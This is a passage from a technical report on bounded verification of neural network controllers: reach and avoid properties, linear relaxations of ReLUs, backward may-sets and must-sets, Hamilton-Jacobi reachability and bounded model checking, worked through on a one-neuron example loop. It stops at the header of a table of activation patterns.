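# Bounded verification of neural network controllers and the role of target sets

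## Neural controllers in a loop and what a bounded check proves

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a machine or process by receiving a description of the system's state at regular intervals and outputting a command each time, such as a turn rate or a motor torque. Bounded verification means trying to prove that the system cannot enter a given set of states within a fixed number of these intervals, or that it must. Safety claims take the first form (two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other), and claims about finishing a task take the second (a drone arrives over its landing pad). *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the fields where such controllers are now common.

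Verifying neural network controllers draws on two older subjects. Control engineers have computed the reachable states of dynamical systems for decades, but their traditional methods were not designed for systems that contain a neural network. Computer scientists have built verifiers for neural networks, but mostly for networks in isolation, such as image classifiers. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) set out to combine the two kinds of analysis in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. This report uses their term, "neural feedback loop", for the combined system, which is also called a "neural feedback system" or "neural network control system".

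### The loop and its parts

The state, x, is a list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. For a vehicle it might hold position and velocity. The policy is the function u that the network computes from the state, and its output is the control input. That input acts on the plant, the control engineer's word for the thing under control. The plant moves to a new state, and the cycle starts again. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write one turn of the cycle as

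x' = x + (F(x) + u(x) + e)·δ

Here x' is the next state and δ is the length of the time step. F(x) is the plant dynamics, the rate at which the state would change without control. The disturbance e can be any vector in a set E and represents influences that nobody can predict exactly, such as gusts of wind. Because e can take many values, each state has a set of possible successors. Many machines have fewer actuators than state variables, and for these *Closing the Loop* multiplies u(x) by a matrix that distributes the control input over the state.

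Whoever poses the question specifies the rest of the problem. The initial set I contains the states where the system may start. The horizon T is the number of steps the check covers. The unsafe set A contains the states to avoid, and the goal set G contains the states to reach. "Target set" means whichever of these two sets is in question. The operating domain D is the region in which the policy is meant to work.

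### The two properties

Let R(t) be the forward reachable set after t steps: every state that the system can occupy at that moment, given any start in I and any permitted disturbances. The avoid property is

for every t from 0 to T, R(t) ∩ A = ∅.

In words, no permitted run is in the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon. For the reach property, let R(t, x) be the same set when the system starts from the single state x. The property is

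for every x in I, there is a t from 0 to T such that R(t, x) ⊆ G.

From every start, the system must reach the goal set G by the horizon, and different starts may arrive at different times. But for any one start, the formula requires a single step at which all the disturbed runs are in G. Suppose that, from the same start, one sequence of gusts brings a drone over its pad only at step 4 and another only at step 6. Both runs reach the goal, but the formula fails because they are never in G at the same step. Everett and colleagues use a stricter version, in which all runs from all starts must be in G at the final step. They also let the unsafe set change from step to step, which suits moving obstacles.

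### A loop that can be solved by hand

Most of the policies in this literature are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative number with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a ReLU to each result. The smallest interesting case has one state variable and one neuron:

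x' = x − 2·ReLU(x)

This is the general rule with F(x) = 0, u(x) = −2·ReLU(x), no disturbance and δ = 1. The domain is [−4, 4], the initial set is [−0.5, 0.5], and the unsafe target set is [−2, −1].

If x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x and the next state is x − 2x = −x. If x is zero or negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the state does not change. In both cases x' = −|x|, so a step can change the sign of the state but not its magnitude. Every initial state has magnitude at most 0.5 and every state in the target set has magnitude at least 1, so the loop is safe. This argument covers any number of steps, which is more than a bounded check would prove. Later examples use the same system because the methods they illustrate do not assume that the magnitude stays constant, and their answers can be compared with the correct one.

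### Triangles and whole numbers

Nobody can reason this way about a policy with hundreds of neurons, so verifiers work with bounds. The simplest method takes an interval of possible values for each input and computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. These intervals don't record how neurons depend on one another. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small network in which one neuron peaks only when both inputs equal 1, and a second peaks only when the inputs are 1 and −1. The interval for the next layer is computed as if both neurons could peak at once, so it includes values that no input can produce.

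A linear relaxation keeps more of this information. It encloses a nonlinear function between straight lines over a stated range, so that each neuron's output stays tied to its input. Take a ReLU whose input lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the ReLU is the identity, and if u is zero or less, it is constant at zero. A straight line describes it exactly in either case, and the neuron is called stable. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and its graph has a bend: flat from l to zero, then rising at 45 degrees to the point (u, u). Now draw a line from the left end of the graph, (l, 0), straight to the right end, (u, u). Together with the two arms of the graph it forms a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The relaxation allows any point in the triangle:

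y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

If l = −1 and u = 3, an input of 0 has a true output of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes this triangle as the strongest convex enclosure given only l and u. Faster methods replace the two lower edges with one line through the origin, y ≥ αx. Any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, and a verifier can tune α to tighten the final bound.

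A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, removes the slack. It is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values. Liao and colleagues present the standard encoding of one unstable ReLU, with a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0 and x ≤ 0, which is the flat arm. Setting a = 1 forces y = x and x ≥ 0, which is the rising arm. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the smaller of the two upper limits on y is largest when they are equal, at a = (x − l)/(u − l). Substituting that value gives the slanted edge of the triangle. The triangle is therefore the exact encoding without the requirement that a be a whole number.

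Exact verification can take a lot of computation, since each unstable neuron adds an either-or choice and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Liao and colleagues tried a full MILP on an image classifier with only 500 ReLUs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. It proved 40 per cent of the images robust to small changes and attacks had ruled out 10 per cent, so half stayed undecided. Difficulty doesn't depend on size alone, and another verifier decided every case on a network with 107,496 ReLUs that its designers had trained to be easy to verify. These figures are for one pass through a network, but a run of T steps passes through the policy T times.

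### Sound, complete, inconclusive

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines soundness and completeness, the terms researchers use to judge a verifier. A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. A proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound. A method that relies on relaxation alone usually gives up completeness for speed. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), such a method never certifies a network that violates the property, but it fails to certify some networks that satisfy it.

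Suppose a verifier computes an outer approximation of R(t), a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. If this larger set misses A, then so does R(t), and the avoid property holds at that step. If the larger set touches A, the result is inconclusive because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run can reach, and proving danger requires an actual run that ends in A.

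Branch-and-bound is the usual remedy for an inconclusive result. The verifier splits the input range, or splits on whether an unstable neuron is on or off, and bounds each part separately. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a widely used tool that first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of linear bounds, and starts splitting only if both fail. Splitting makes the method complete in principle, but the tool runs under a time limit and returns "unknown" if it can't resolve a problem in time.

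### One decision against many steps

Much of the work on neural network verification concerns single decisions. It checks that for every input in one set, the network's output lies in another. One of the most popular test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a very large table of turn advisories into 45 neural networks, which issue a new advisory every second. A typical single-decision property is that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn.

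Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties do not establish that the aircraft stay apart. That depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the networks command each second afterwards. When they analysed the closed loop, they found near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute of computation, and confirmed them on the original networks. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider that jump a strong candidate for the cause.

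A policy's actions also determine which states it reaches next, so small errors can add up. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small perturbations at every step and still violate safety over a long run. Tools that check a single decision remain useful as components, because a verifier can use them to bound one step of the whole loop and then feed the result into the next.

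### What a positive verdict covers

A sound "safe" verdict covers the infinitely many runs that start in I under any permitted sequence of disturbances. It holds only for T steps and for the policy that was checked, so a claim about step T + 1 needs a further argument, and retraining the network voids the verdict. One of Bak and Tran's proofs, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before the networks run, and they warn that safety of the rounded version does not imply safety of the original. They also observe that floating-point arithmetic can make some verifiers unsound.

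The result of a bounded check also depends on the modelled dynamics. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known, but real systems deviate from their models. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. A collision found under such idealised assumptions is stronger evidence against the controller, but a proof of safety under them is weaker evidence that the real system is safe.

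Checking for collisions only at discrete time steps can also miss some of them. Bak and Tran test once a second, and count a horizontal separation below 500 feet as unsafe when no vertical separation remains. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the top speed in the study, close 2,400 feet between tests, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide unsafe zone without being in it at either test. Bak and Tran say that known continuous-time techniques could extend their analysis to cover such cases.

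### What simulation can and cannot do

Simulation runs the loop from sampled starting states and watches for failures. It takes little compute and is often effective. In the experiments of *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), uniform random sampling found most of the failing runs. A failure found this way proves that the modeled system can fail, but finding none doesn't prove that it is safe, because a finite sample leaves almost all starting states untried. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class the search for counterexamples among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification.

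Bak and Tran measured the difference on a system they already knew to be unsafe. They simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, there were 17.07 collisions per batch on average. With the aircraft changing relative altitude, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches had none. In that second setting, no simulated collision involved an own aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the closed-loop analysis produced one at 964. A batch of 1.5 million runs with no collisions supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a collision under the sampled distribution is below about two in a million. The observed rate, roughly one in 21 million, is well below that bound.

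## Target sets and the states that lead to them

A simulation runs forward from a starting state, so it can easily miss a rare collision. Backward analysis starts from the states in which the aircraft are already too close and works out which earlier states lead to them. The analyst has to define these unsafe states exactly, and then decide what "lead to" means when the control input, the disturbance and the time of arrival can all vary.

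### Describing a target

In an air traffic control example from *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the unsafe target set contains all the states in which two aircraft are closer than the five-mile horizontal separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. For a drone that has to land, the target set might contain all the states in which it is just above the pad and moving slowly enough.

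The same region can be unsafe in one problem and a goal in another, so which earlier states matter depends on how the region is used. If the target is an unsafe set A, the analyst looks for every state from which the system could reach A, because the system should not be allowed to start in any of them. If the target is a goal set G, the analyst looks for states from which the system is certain to reach G.

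Most tools also restrict the target's shape. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) requires a polyhedron, a region defined by a list of linear inequalities. Other methods use a function that is negative inside the target and positive outside it. This is typically the signed distance to the target's boundary, according to *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026). The unsafe set of the hand-solved loop, [−2, −1], can be described either way, as the set where x ≤ −1 and −x ≤ 2 or as the set where |x + 1.5| − 0.5 ≤ 0.

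### Some control, or this policy

A car parked facing a wall could hit the wall if somebody pressed the accelerator. Whether it will hit the wall depends on the driver. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, define a separate set for each of these ideas. Let f(x, v) be the next state when the system is in state x and receives control input v, and let U be the set of control inputs that the machine permits. Leaving disturbances aside for the moment, the two sets for a target X are

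backreachable set = { x : f(x, v) ∈ X for some v in U }

backprojection set = { x : f(x, u(x)) ∈ X }

The backreachable set contains the states from which some permitted input leads to the target. The backprojection set contains the states from which the given policy leads to the target. As long as the policy's outputs stay within the limits in U, the backprojection set lies inside the backreachable set.

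In the hand-solved loop, the next state is x + v, and the policy sets v = −2·ReLU(x). Suppose the actuator can produce any v from −8 to 0, which covers every policy output on the domain [−4, 4]. These inputs can't raise the state, so no state below −2 can reach the target [−2, −1], but some input brings each state from −2 to 4 into it. The backreachable set is therefore [−2, 4]. Under the policy, the next state is −|x|, which is in the target when |x| is between 1 and 2, so the backprojection set consists of [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. The initial set [−0.5, 0.5] is inside the backreachable set but doesn't overlap the backprojection set. This policy therefore doesn't drive the initial states into the unsafe set in one step, although a different controller could.

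Retraining the network changes u(x), so the old backprojection set is no longer valid. As an extreme case, suppose the new network outputs −1.5 in every state. The next state is then x − 1.5, and the backprojection set of [−2, −1] is [−0.5, 0.5], which is the initial set. Every initial state now enters the unsafe set after one step, but an engineer who relied on the old backprojection set would still call the loop safe. The backreachable set is still [−2, 4] because, as Rober and colleagues note, it depends on the control limits and not on the policy. It would change if engineers fitted a stronger actuator or corrected their model of the plant. Retraining could also change it if they had estimated the control limits from the old network's outputs.

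A proof that uses only the backreachable set therefore still holds after the network is retrained. If the hand-solved loop started in [−4, −3], no policy within the limits could bring it into [−2, −1], so there would be no need to examine the network. Such cases are uncommon near real hazards, since a vehicle close to an obstacle can usually be steered into it. Rober and colleagues call the backreachable set a very conservative stand-in for the states that reach the target under the policy. They use it as a bounded region in which to relax the network before searching for the backprojection set.

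### May-sets and must-sets

With disturbances, one state has several possible successors, and some may land in the target while others miss it. Let R(t, x) again be the set of states that the system can occupy t steps after starting from x, with the policy fixed. Akinwande and colleagues define two sets for a target X:

may-set: may(X, t) = { x : R(t, x) ∩ X ≠ ∅ }

must-set: must(X, t) = { x : R(t, x) ⊆ X }

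If the system starts in the may-set, at least one sequence of disturbances puts it in X at step t, and if it starts in the must-set, every sequence does. If there are no disturbances, R(t, x) contains a single state and both sets equal the backprojection set.

Now add a disturbance of at most 0.2 in either direction to the hand-solved loop:

x' = −|x| + e, with |e| ≤ 0.2

After one step from x, the state can be anywhere from −|x| − 0.2 to −|x| + 0.2. This interval touches the target [−2, −1] if its lower end is at most −1 and its upper end is at least −2. The lower end gives |x| ≥ 0.8 and the upper end gives |x| ≤ 2.2, so the may-set is

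0.8 ≤ |x| ≤ 2.2

For the must-set, the whole interval has to fit inside the target. Its lower end must be at least −2, which gives |x| ≤ 1.8, and its upper end must be at most −1, which gives |x| ≥ 1.2. The must-set is

1.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.8

Without the disturbance, both sets were 1 ≤ |x| ≤ 2. The disturbance moves each limit by 0.2, outwards for the may-set and inwards for the must-set. The state x = 1 is in the may-set only. Its successors range from −1.2 to −0.8, so whether the system lands in the target depends on the disturbance.

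Repeating the calculation with the latest set as the new target gives the sets for longer runs. After two steps the may-set is 0.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 2.4 and the must-set is 1.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.6. For three steps the may-set is 0.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 2.6. The three-step must-set is empty because three disturbances can spread the outcomes from a start near the middle of the two-step must-set over an interval of length 1.2, and the target is only 1 long.

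The three-step may-set also overlaps the initial set [−0.5, 0.5]. From x = 0.5, three disturbances of −0.2 take the system to −0.7, −0.9 and then −1.1, which is unsafe. The undisturbed loop is safe for any number of steps, but the disturbed loop satisfies the avoid property only for horizons up to T = 2.

### One name for several sets

The terminology is not settled. Akinwande and colleagues use "backward reachable set" for the states that reach the target under the network's own policy, which Rober and colleagues call the backprojection set. They point out that earlier work had reserved "backward reachable set" for the states from which at least one admissible control leads to the target. Albool and Shoukry also use the term for the inputs that one fixed network maps into the target.

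Control theorists often define backward reachable sets with the control and the disturbance acting against each other. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, call the states that cannot avoid the target the minimal backward reachable set. Their maximal set contains the states that some control can steer into the target despite the worst disturbance. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) defines a "disturbance minimal reach set" as the states from which some controller can keep the system within a sequence of target sets despite the worst disturbance. Despite its name, this set is closer to Wetzlinger and Althoff's maximal set than to their minimal one. The safest way to compare two papers is to check in their formulas whether the control and the disturbance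 each act toward the target or away from it.

### Which way an approximation can err

Verifiers can rarely compute may-sets and must-sets exactly for a real network, so they approximate them. An error in one direction can produce a false proof, while the opposite error at worst causes the verifier to miss a valid one.

Proving avoidance requires, for every step up to the horizon, an outer approximation of the may-set of A that is disjoint from the initial set I. The approximation contains every state that could lead to A, so no state outside it can. An inner approximation is not enough, because it can leave out states that could lead to A. Suppose the disturbed loop could start anywhere in [−0.85, 0.5], and a tool had found only the part of the may-set where 0.9 ≤ |x| ≤ 2.1. That part is disjoint from the initial set, but a disturbance of −0.2 moves the state from −0.85 to −1.05, which is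 inside the unsafe set.

Proving that every initial state reaches G requires an inner approximation of the must-set of G that contains I. Every state in this approximation is certain to reach G, so every state in I is too. An outer approximation would be dangerous here because it can include states that may miss G. For example, suppose the goal is [−2, −1] and a tool returns 1.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.9 for the must-set. This set contains the initial state 1.15, but a disturbance of +0.2 takes that state to −0.95, just outside the goal.

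The opposite approximations can still disprove a claim:

| Approximation for t steps | Result that settles something | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Outer, may-set of A | It misses I | No run from I is in A at step t |
| Inner, may-set of A | It overlaps I | Some run from I is in A at step t, so the avoid property fails |
| Inner, must-set of G | It contains I | Every run from I is in G at step t |
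| Outer, must-set of G | It does not contain all of I | Some run from I is outside G at step t |

Any other result is inconclusive. For example, the smallest single interval that contains the one-step may-set of the disturbed loop is [−2.2, 2.2]. This interval is a sound outer approximation, but it proves nothing because it fills the gap between the two pieces of the may-set and covers the whole initial set. Simulation falls under the second row of the table. The starting state of a simulated collision is an inner approximation of a may-set, so if that state lies in I, it is enough to refute the avoid property.

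The two safe directions are really one rule. A state outside the may-set of A has no successors in A, so all its successors lie in the complement of A. It therefore belongs to the must-set of that complement:

complement of may(A, t) = must(complement of A, t)

Avoiding A at step t means being in the complement of A at step t. If we take an outer approximation of the may-set of A, the states outside it form an inner approximation of the states that are certain to avoid A.

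Rober and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a relaxed network, which gives upper and lower bounds on the control input instead of its exact value. If the target is an obstacle, they keep every state from which at least one input between the bounds leads to it, but if the target is a goal, they keep only the states from which all such inputs do. The uncertainty about the network's output acts as a disturbance.

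Albool and Shoukry compute an inner and an outer approximation together, for networks whose activation functions are polynomials rather than ReLUs. Their method certifies that inputs in the inner set reach the target and that inputs outside the outer set do not. Inputs between the two sets are undecided, and the tool can spend more computing time on them. Goubault and Putot (2019) study more generally what inner and outer approximations can prove, including properties that combine reaching with avoiding.

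Choosing the direction of approximation is easier in forward analysis because the same outer approximation can prove both avoidance and reaching. If it fits inside G, so does the true reachable set. Akinwande and colleagues explain that backward analysis needs an outer approximation of one set to prove avoidance and an inner approximation of another to prove reaching. The algorithms for the two kinds of approximation are quite different.

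### Arriving together or separately

"Every start reaches the goal by step T" can be read in more than one way. For example, a cart starts anywhere between 0 and 2 metres along a track and moves one metre to the right at each step. The goal is the stretch from 3 to 4 metres. If the cart starts between 1 and 2 metres, it is in the goal at step 2. If it starts between 0 and 1, it is there at step 3. Every start reaches the goal within three steps, but the possible positions are never all in the goal at the same step, because they always cover two metres and the goal covers only one.

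The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". The reach property as first defined begins with "for every x in I", so it allows individual arrival times. Swapping the two phrases gives the common-time property:

there is a t from 0 to T such that, for every x in I, R(t, x) ⊆ G

If the paths from all initial states are in the goal at a common time, then each path reaches the goal at some time. The converse can fail, as in the cart example. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) uses the individual form, requiring the path from each initial state to reach the goal within a finite horizon. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) instead fixes a step H at which the system must move from one region to the next, whatever its initial state, much as Everett and colleagues fix the final step.

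Many tools check the common-time property because it takes a single comparison of sets. Forward analysis normally computes one reachable set for all the starts together, without recording which state came from which start. The tool can check whether that set lies inside G at some step, and if it does, the individual property holds too. To check the individual property directly, the tool would have to track infinitely many starts separately.

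Splitting the initial set recovers some of the cases that the stronger check misses. If the verifier splits the cart's starting positions at the 1-metre mark, all starts in the lower half arrive at step 3 and all starts in the upper half at step 2. Working backward from the target with must-sets gives the same answer. The cart's must-set is [1, 2] for two steps and [0, 1] for three, and it takes both to cover the initial set. In general, the individual property holds exactly when the must-sets for steps 0 to T together cover I, and the common-time property holds when a single must-set covers I.

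A still weaker requirement lets each disturbed run arrive at its own time, even when runs share the same start. The drone from the earlier example, whose arrival step depends on the gusts, meets this requirement but fails the other two. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Mitchell proves a general result that covers this case. His reach sets each concern one exact time, while his reach tube concerns any time up to the horizon. If every input has to lead to the target, the union of the reach sets can be smaller than the tube, because each set requires all inputs to reach the target at the same time, while the tube lets the arrival time depend on the input.

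This complication doesn't arise for avoidance. The avoid property requires that no combination of a start, a disturbance and a time ends in A. Whether such a combination exists doesn't depend on the order in which the three are listed, so the union of the may-sets is exactly the set of states that can enter A by the horizon. Mitchell shows that, for worst-case inputs, exact forward and backward calculations also lead to the same conclusion about safety. Differences between the two directions come from the approximations.

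### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Backward search from a target set is much older than neural controllers. Its best-known form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the problem as a game between the control and the disturbance. For an unsafe target, Bansal and colleagues define the backward reachable set as the states from which the disturbance can drive the system into the target whatever the control does. If the target is a goal, the set contains the states from which some control can drive the system to the goal despite the worst disturbance.

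The calculation begins with a function that measures the signed distance to the target. The control acts to maximize this distance at the end of the horizon, and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The value of a state is the final distance reached from it when both act optimally. A partial differential equation describes how this value changes as the horizon lengthens, and it is usually solved numerically on a grid over the state space. States with a value of zero or less make up the backward reachable set. The slope of the value function also determines the best control input in each state, so the method produces a controller along with the set.

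To establish safety over a whole period, the analyst needs a tube, which accounts for any entry into the unsafe set along the way, rather than a set for the final moment. Mitchell explains that for each single moment there may be a control that has the system outside the unsafe set, perhaps because the system has already passed through it.

Definitions differ in whether the disturbance can respond to the control. Bansal and colleagues let it respond at each instant to the control just chosen. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) uses a formula that fixes the disturbance first and requires it to work against every control. A disturbance that can respond is at least as powerful as one fixed in advance, so Bansal and colleagues' definition counts at least as many states as unsafe.

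In a neural feedback loop, the network determines the control, so only the disturbance is free to vary. *BURNS* (2025) analyzes systems that a given network already controls, and contrasts this with Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which computes both a reachable set and a control policy. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) likewise seeks both the states from which failure is inevitable and an optimal safe policy.

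A state that is safe under the best control may be unsafe under the network. In the disturbed hand-solved loop with unsafe set [−2, −1], an input of 0 at state 1.5 would keep the next state between 1.3 and 1.7, outside the unsafe set. The network instead outputs −3, which puts the next state between −1.7 and −1.3, inside the unsafe set. If [−2, −1] is a goal instead, the network may miss it from a state where the best control would reach it. From 0.3, an input of −1.8 would be certain to reach the goal, but the network outputs −0.6, which is not enough to reach it.

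The standard Hamilton-Jacobi sets are therefore too optimistic for certifying a fixed network. The states that no control can save are only part of the network's may-set, and the states that some control can bring to the goal may include many outside its must-set. The sets can still rule out retraining as a repair. If a permitted starting state is one that no control can save, no retraining will make the controller safe from there, and the engineers would have to change the machine or forbid that start.

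*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is one exception. It defines the feasible region of a single policy as the states from which that policy always satisfies the safety constraints. It also cites earlier work that computes a value function for a specific policy.

The grid also limits how large a system the method can handle. With 100 points along each axis, two state variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. This growth comes from the grid rather than from the backward question itself. Wetzlinger and Althoff work with whole sets instead of grid points, and the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. They analyse systems with more than a hundred state variables, but their algorithms apply only to linear systems. Other researchers train a neural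 network to approximate the value function. This avoids the grid, but the approximation can label an unsafe state as safe, so it needs its own verification. Yang and colleagues report that this can take more than two hours for a fairly small value network with four state variables.

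## Infeasible paths and the unrolled loop

Backward sets describe every state that can lead to the target, whereas bounded model checking searches for a single run. It encodes the whole run, from step 0 to step T, as one system of constraints and passes it to a solver, which either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist.

### One formula for the whole run

The verifier makes T copies of the plant dynamics and T copies of the policy, and feeds the state that leaves each copy into the next. For an unsafe set A, the constraints are

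x₀ ∈ I

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + u(xₜ) + eₜ)·δ and eₜ ∈ E, for t from 0 to T − 1

xₜ ∈ A for some t from 0 to T

Each disturbance eₜ is a free variable, so the solver can choose the worst value at every step. A solution is a candidate failure: a starting state, a sequence of disturbances and the states they produce. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no run from I enters A by step T.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Assumptions Ordering in CAR-Based Model Checking*, describe bounded model checking as very fast at finding bugs a few steps from the start, but unable to prove their absence. They are writing about hardware, where a property usually has to hold for any number of steps. When the property only covers steps up to T, failing to find a bug can prove that there is none, provided that the solver has ruled out every assignment.

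For the hand-solved loop with T = 2, let y₀ and y₁ be the outputs of the two copies of the neuron. The constraints are

−0.5 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.5

x₁ = x₀ − 2y₀ and x₂ = x₁ − 2y₁

−2 ≤ x₂ ≤ −1

together with y₀ = ReLU(x₀) and y₁ = ReLU(x₁). It is enough to place the target constraint on x₂, because a state in [−2, −1] never changes, so a run that entered the unsafe set earlier would still be there at step 2. The two ReLU equations are the only nonlinear part, and the mixed-integer encoding expresses each of them with one whole-number variable. A policy with 500 neurons and a horizon of 20 steps would need up to 10,000 such variables.

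### When a candidate is real

If the encoding and the solver's arithmetic are both exact, every solution is a run of the modelled system. An engineer can check a solution by starting the loop at x₀, applying the listed disturbances and seeing whether it enters A. This replay also catches candidates that result only from rounding.

A relaxed encoding can produce a false candidate, one that the real loop cannot reach. Suppose a verifier checks one step of the hand-solved loop and replaces the ReLU with its triangle relaxation over the whole domain [−4, 4]. The triangle's upper edge gives y ≤ 0.5x + 2, so the solver can choose x₀ = 0 and y₀ = 0.75, which gives x₁ = −1.5, inside the unsafe set. The true output at 0 is 0, so the real loop stays at 0 and the candidate is a result of the relaxation.

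A failed replay does not prove safety either, since a different assignment might be real. The verifier has to tighten the encoding and repeat the query. Here it can draw the triangle over the initial set [−0.5, 0.5] instead. The upper edge becomes y ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, so x₁ = x₀ − 2y₀ is at least −0.5, which rules out the false candidate. The second result proves safety even though the encoding is still relaxed, because a relaxation only adds assignments.

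### Paths through a hybrid automaton

With one large formula, the solver has to work through all the either-or choices. Another approach fixes the choices first and tests one combination at a time. Researchers developed it for hybrid automata, which model systems that switch between modes, such as a heater that turns on and off.

In a linear hybrid automaton, each mode (or "location") gives every variable a range of possible rates of change. It may also have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. A transition from one mode to another can have a guard, a condition that must hold at the moment of switching, and it can reset variables to new values. A path lists modes in the order the system visits them, but doesn't specify how long the system stays in each. A path is feasible if some choice of durations satisfies all the conditions along the way.

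For a fixed path, these conditions are linear inequalities in the durations and the values of the variables, so a linear program can determine whether the path is feasible. Such programs can cover very long paths. In *Path-oriented bounded reachability analysis of composed linear hybrid systems*, Bu and Li (2010) checked a railway crossing in which a train, a gate and a controller each ran through its cycle 250 times. The linear program had 19,513 constraints and took about 52 minutes.

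The number of paths is the harder problem, because it can grow exponentially with the bound on their length. In *IIS-Guided DFS for Efficient Bounded Reachability Analysis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, Bu, Yang and Li (2011) search the paths depth first, extending a path one mode at a time and backing up when they can go no further. When a path is infeasible, they look for the reason and use it to discard other paths.

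One of their examples has a path that runs through modes v2, v3 and v4. On entry to v3, the automaton resets x and y to 1. In v3, x rises at rate 2 and y at rate 1, and the invariant requires x < 5. Mode v4 requires y > 4. If the system stays in v3 for a time d, then

x = 1 + 2d < 5, so d < 2

y = 1 + d > 4, so d > 3

No duration satisfies both. These constraints form an irreducible infeasible set, meaning that they have no solution together but do have one if any single constraint is removed. Bu and colleagues also list the guard on the transition to v4, x > 3, but the contradiction remains without it, so it does not belong in an irreducible set.

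The conflict involves only v2, v3 and v4. The path before v2 has no effect on it, because the resets overwrite the earlier values of x and y. The search therefore backs up to v3 and tries another exit. It also stores the segment v2 → v3 → v4, so that it can reject any later path containing that segment without calling the solver.

Bu and colleagues compared three versions of the search. The "eager" version tests a path every time it adds a mode, while the "lazy" version tests it only when the path ends in the target mode. The third version is lazy but also extracts and stores conflicts. The table shows the number of linear programs and the running time, with a two-hour limit, on a model of an automated highway with five cars, where the target mode represents a collision.

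| Bound on path length | Eager | Lazy | Lazy with stored conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,045 (28 s) | 340 (1.3 s) | 20 (0.7 s) |
| 15 | 65,533 (823 s) | 21,844 (80 s) | 20 (1.6 s) |
| 20 | Out of time | 349,524 (1,690 s) | 20 (28 s) |
| 25 | Out of time | Out of time | 20 (1,242 s) |

Twenty linear programs were enough at every bound, but the running time still rose steeply. The search has to go through the remaining paths and compare them with the stored conflicts, and Bu and colleagues note that this comparison becomes slow when there are many candidates.

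Lazy search did not always help by itself. On a small sample automaton with a bound of 40, it solved about 2.5 million linear programs, while eager search solved only 23,743 because it detected infeasible paths early and dropped all their extensions. With stored conflicts, two linear programs were enough.

### Activation patterns as paths

A ReLU policy creates paths even if the plant has only one mode. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so N neurons over T steps allow up to 2^(N·T) activation patterns. With 50 neurons and 10 steps, that is more than 10¹⁵⁰. Fixing the pattern makes every ReLU linear. If the plant dynamics are also linear, and linear inequalities define the initial and target sets, one linear program can test the pattern, as it can a path through a hybrid automaton.

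The hand-solved loop has one neuron, so there are four patterns for T = 2. "On" means that the neuron's input is at least zero and "off" means that it is at most zero. None of the four patterns leads from the initial set to the target:

| Neuron at step 0 | Neuron at step 1 | State at step 2 | Why the path is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
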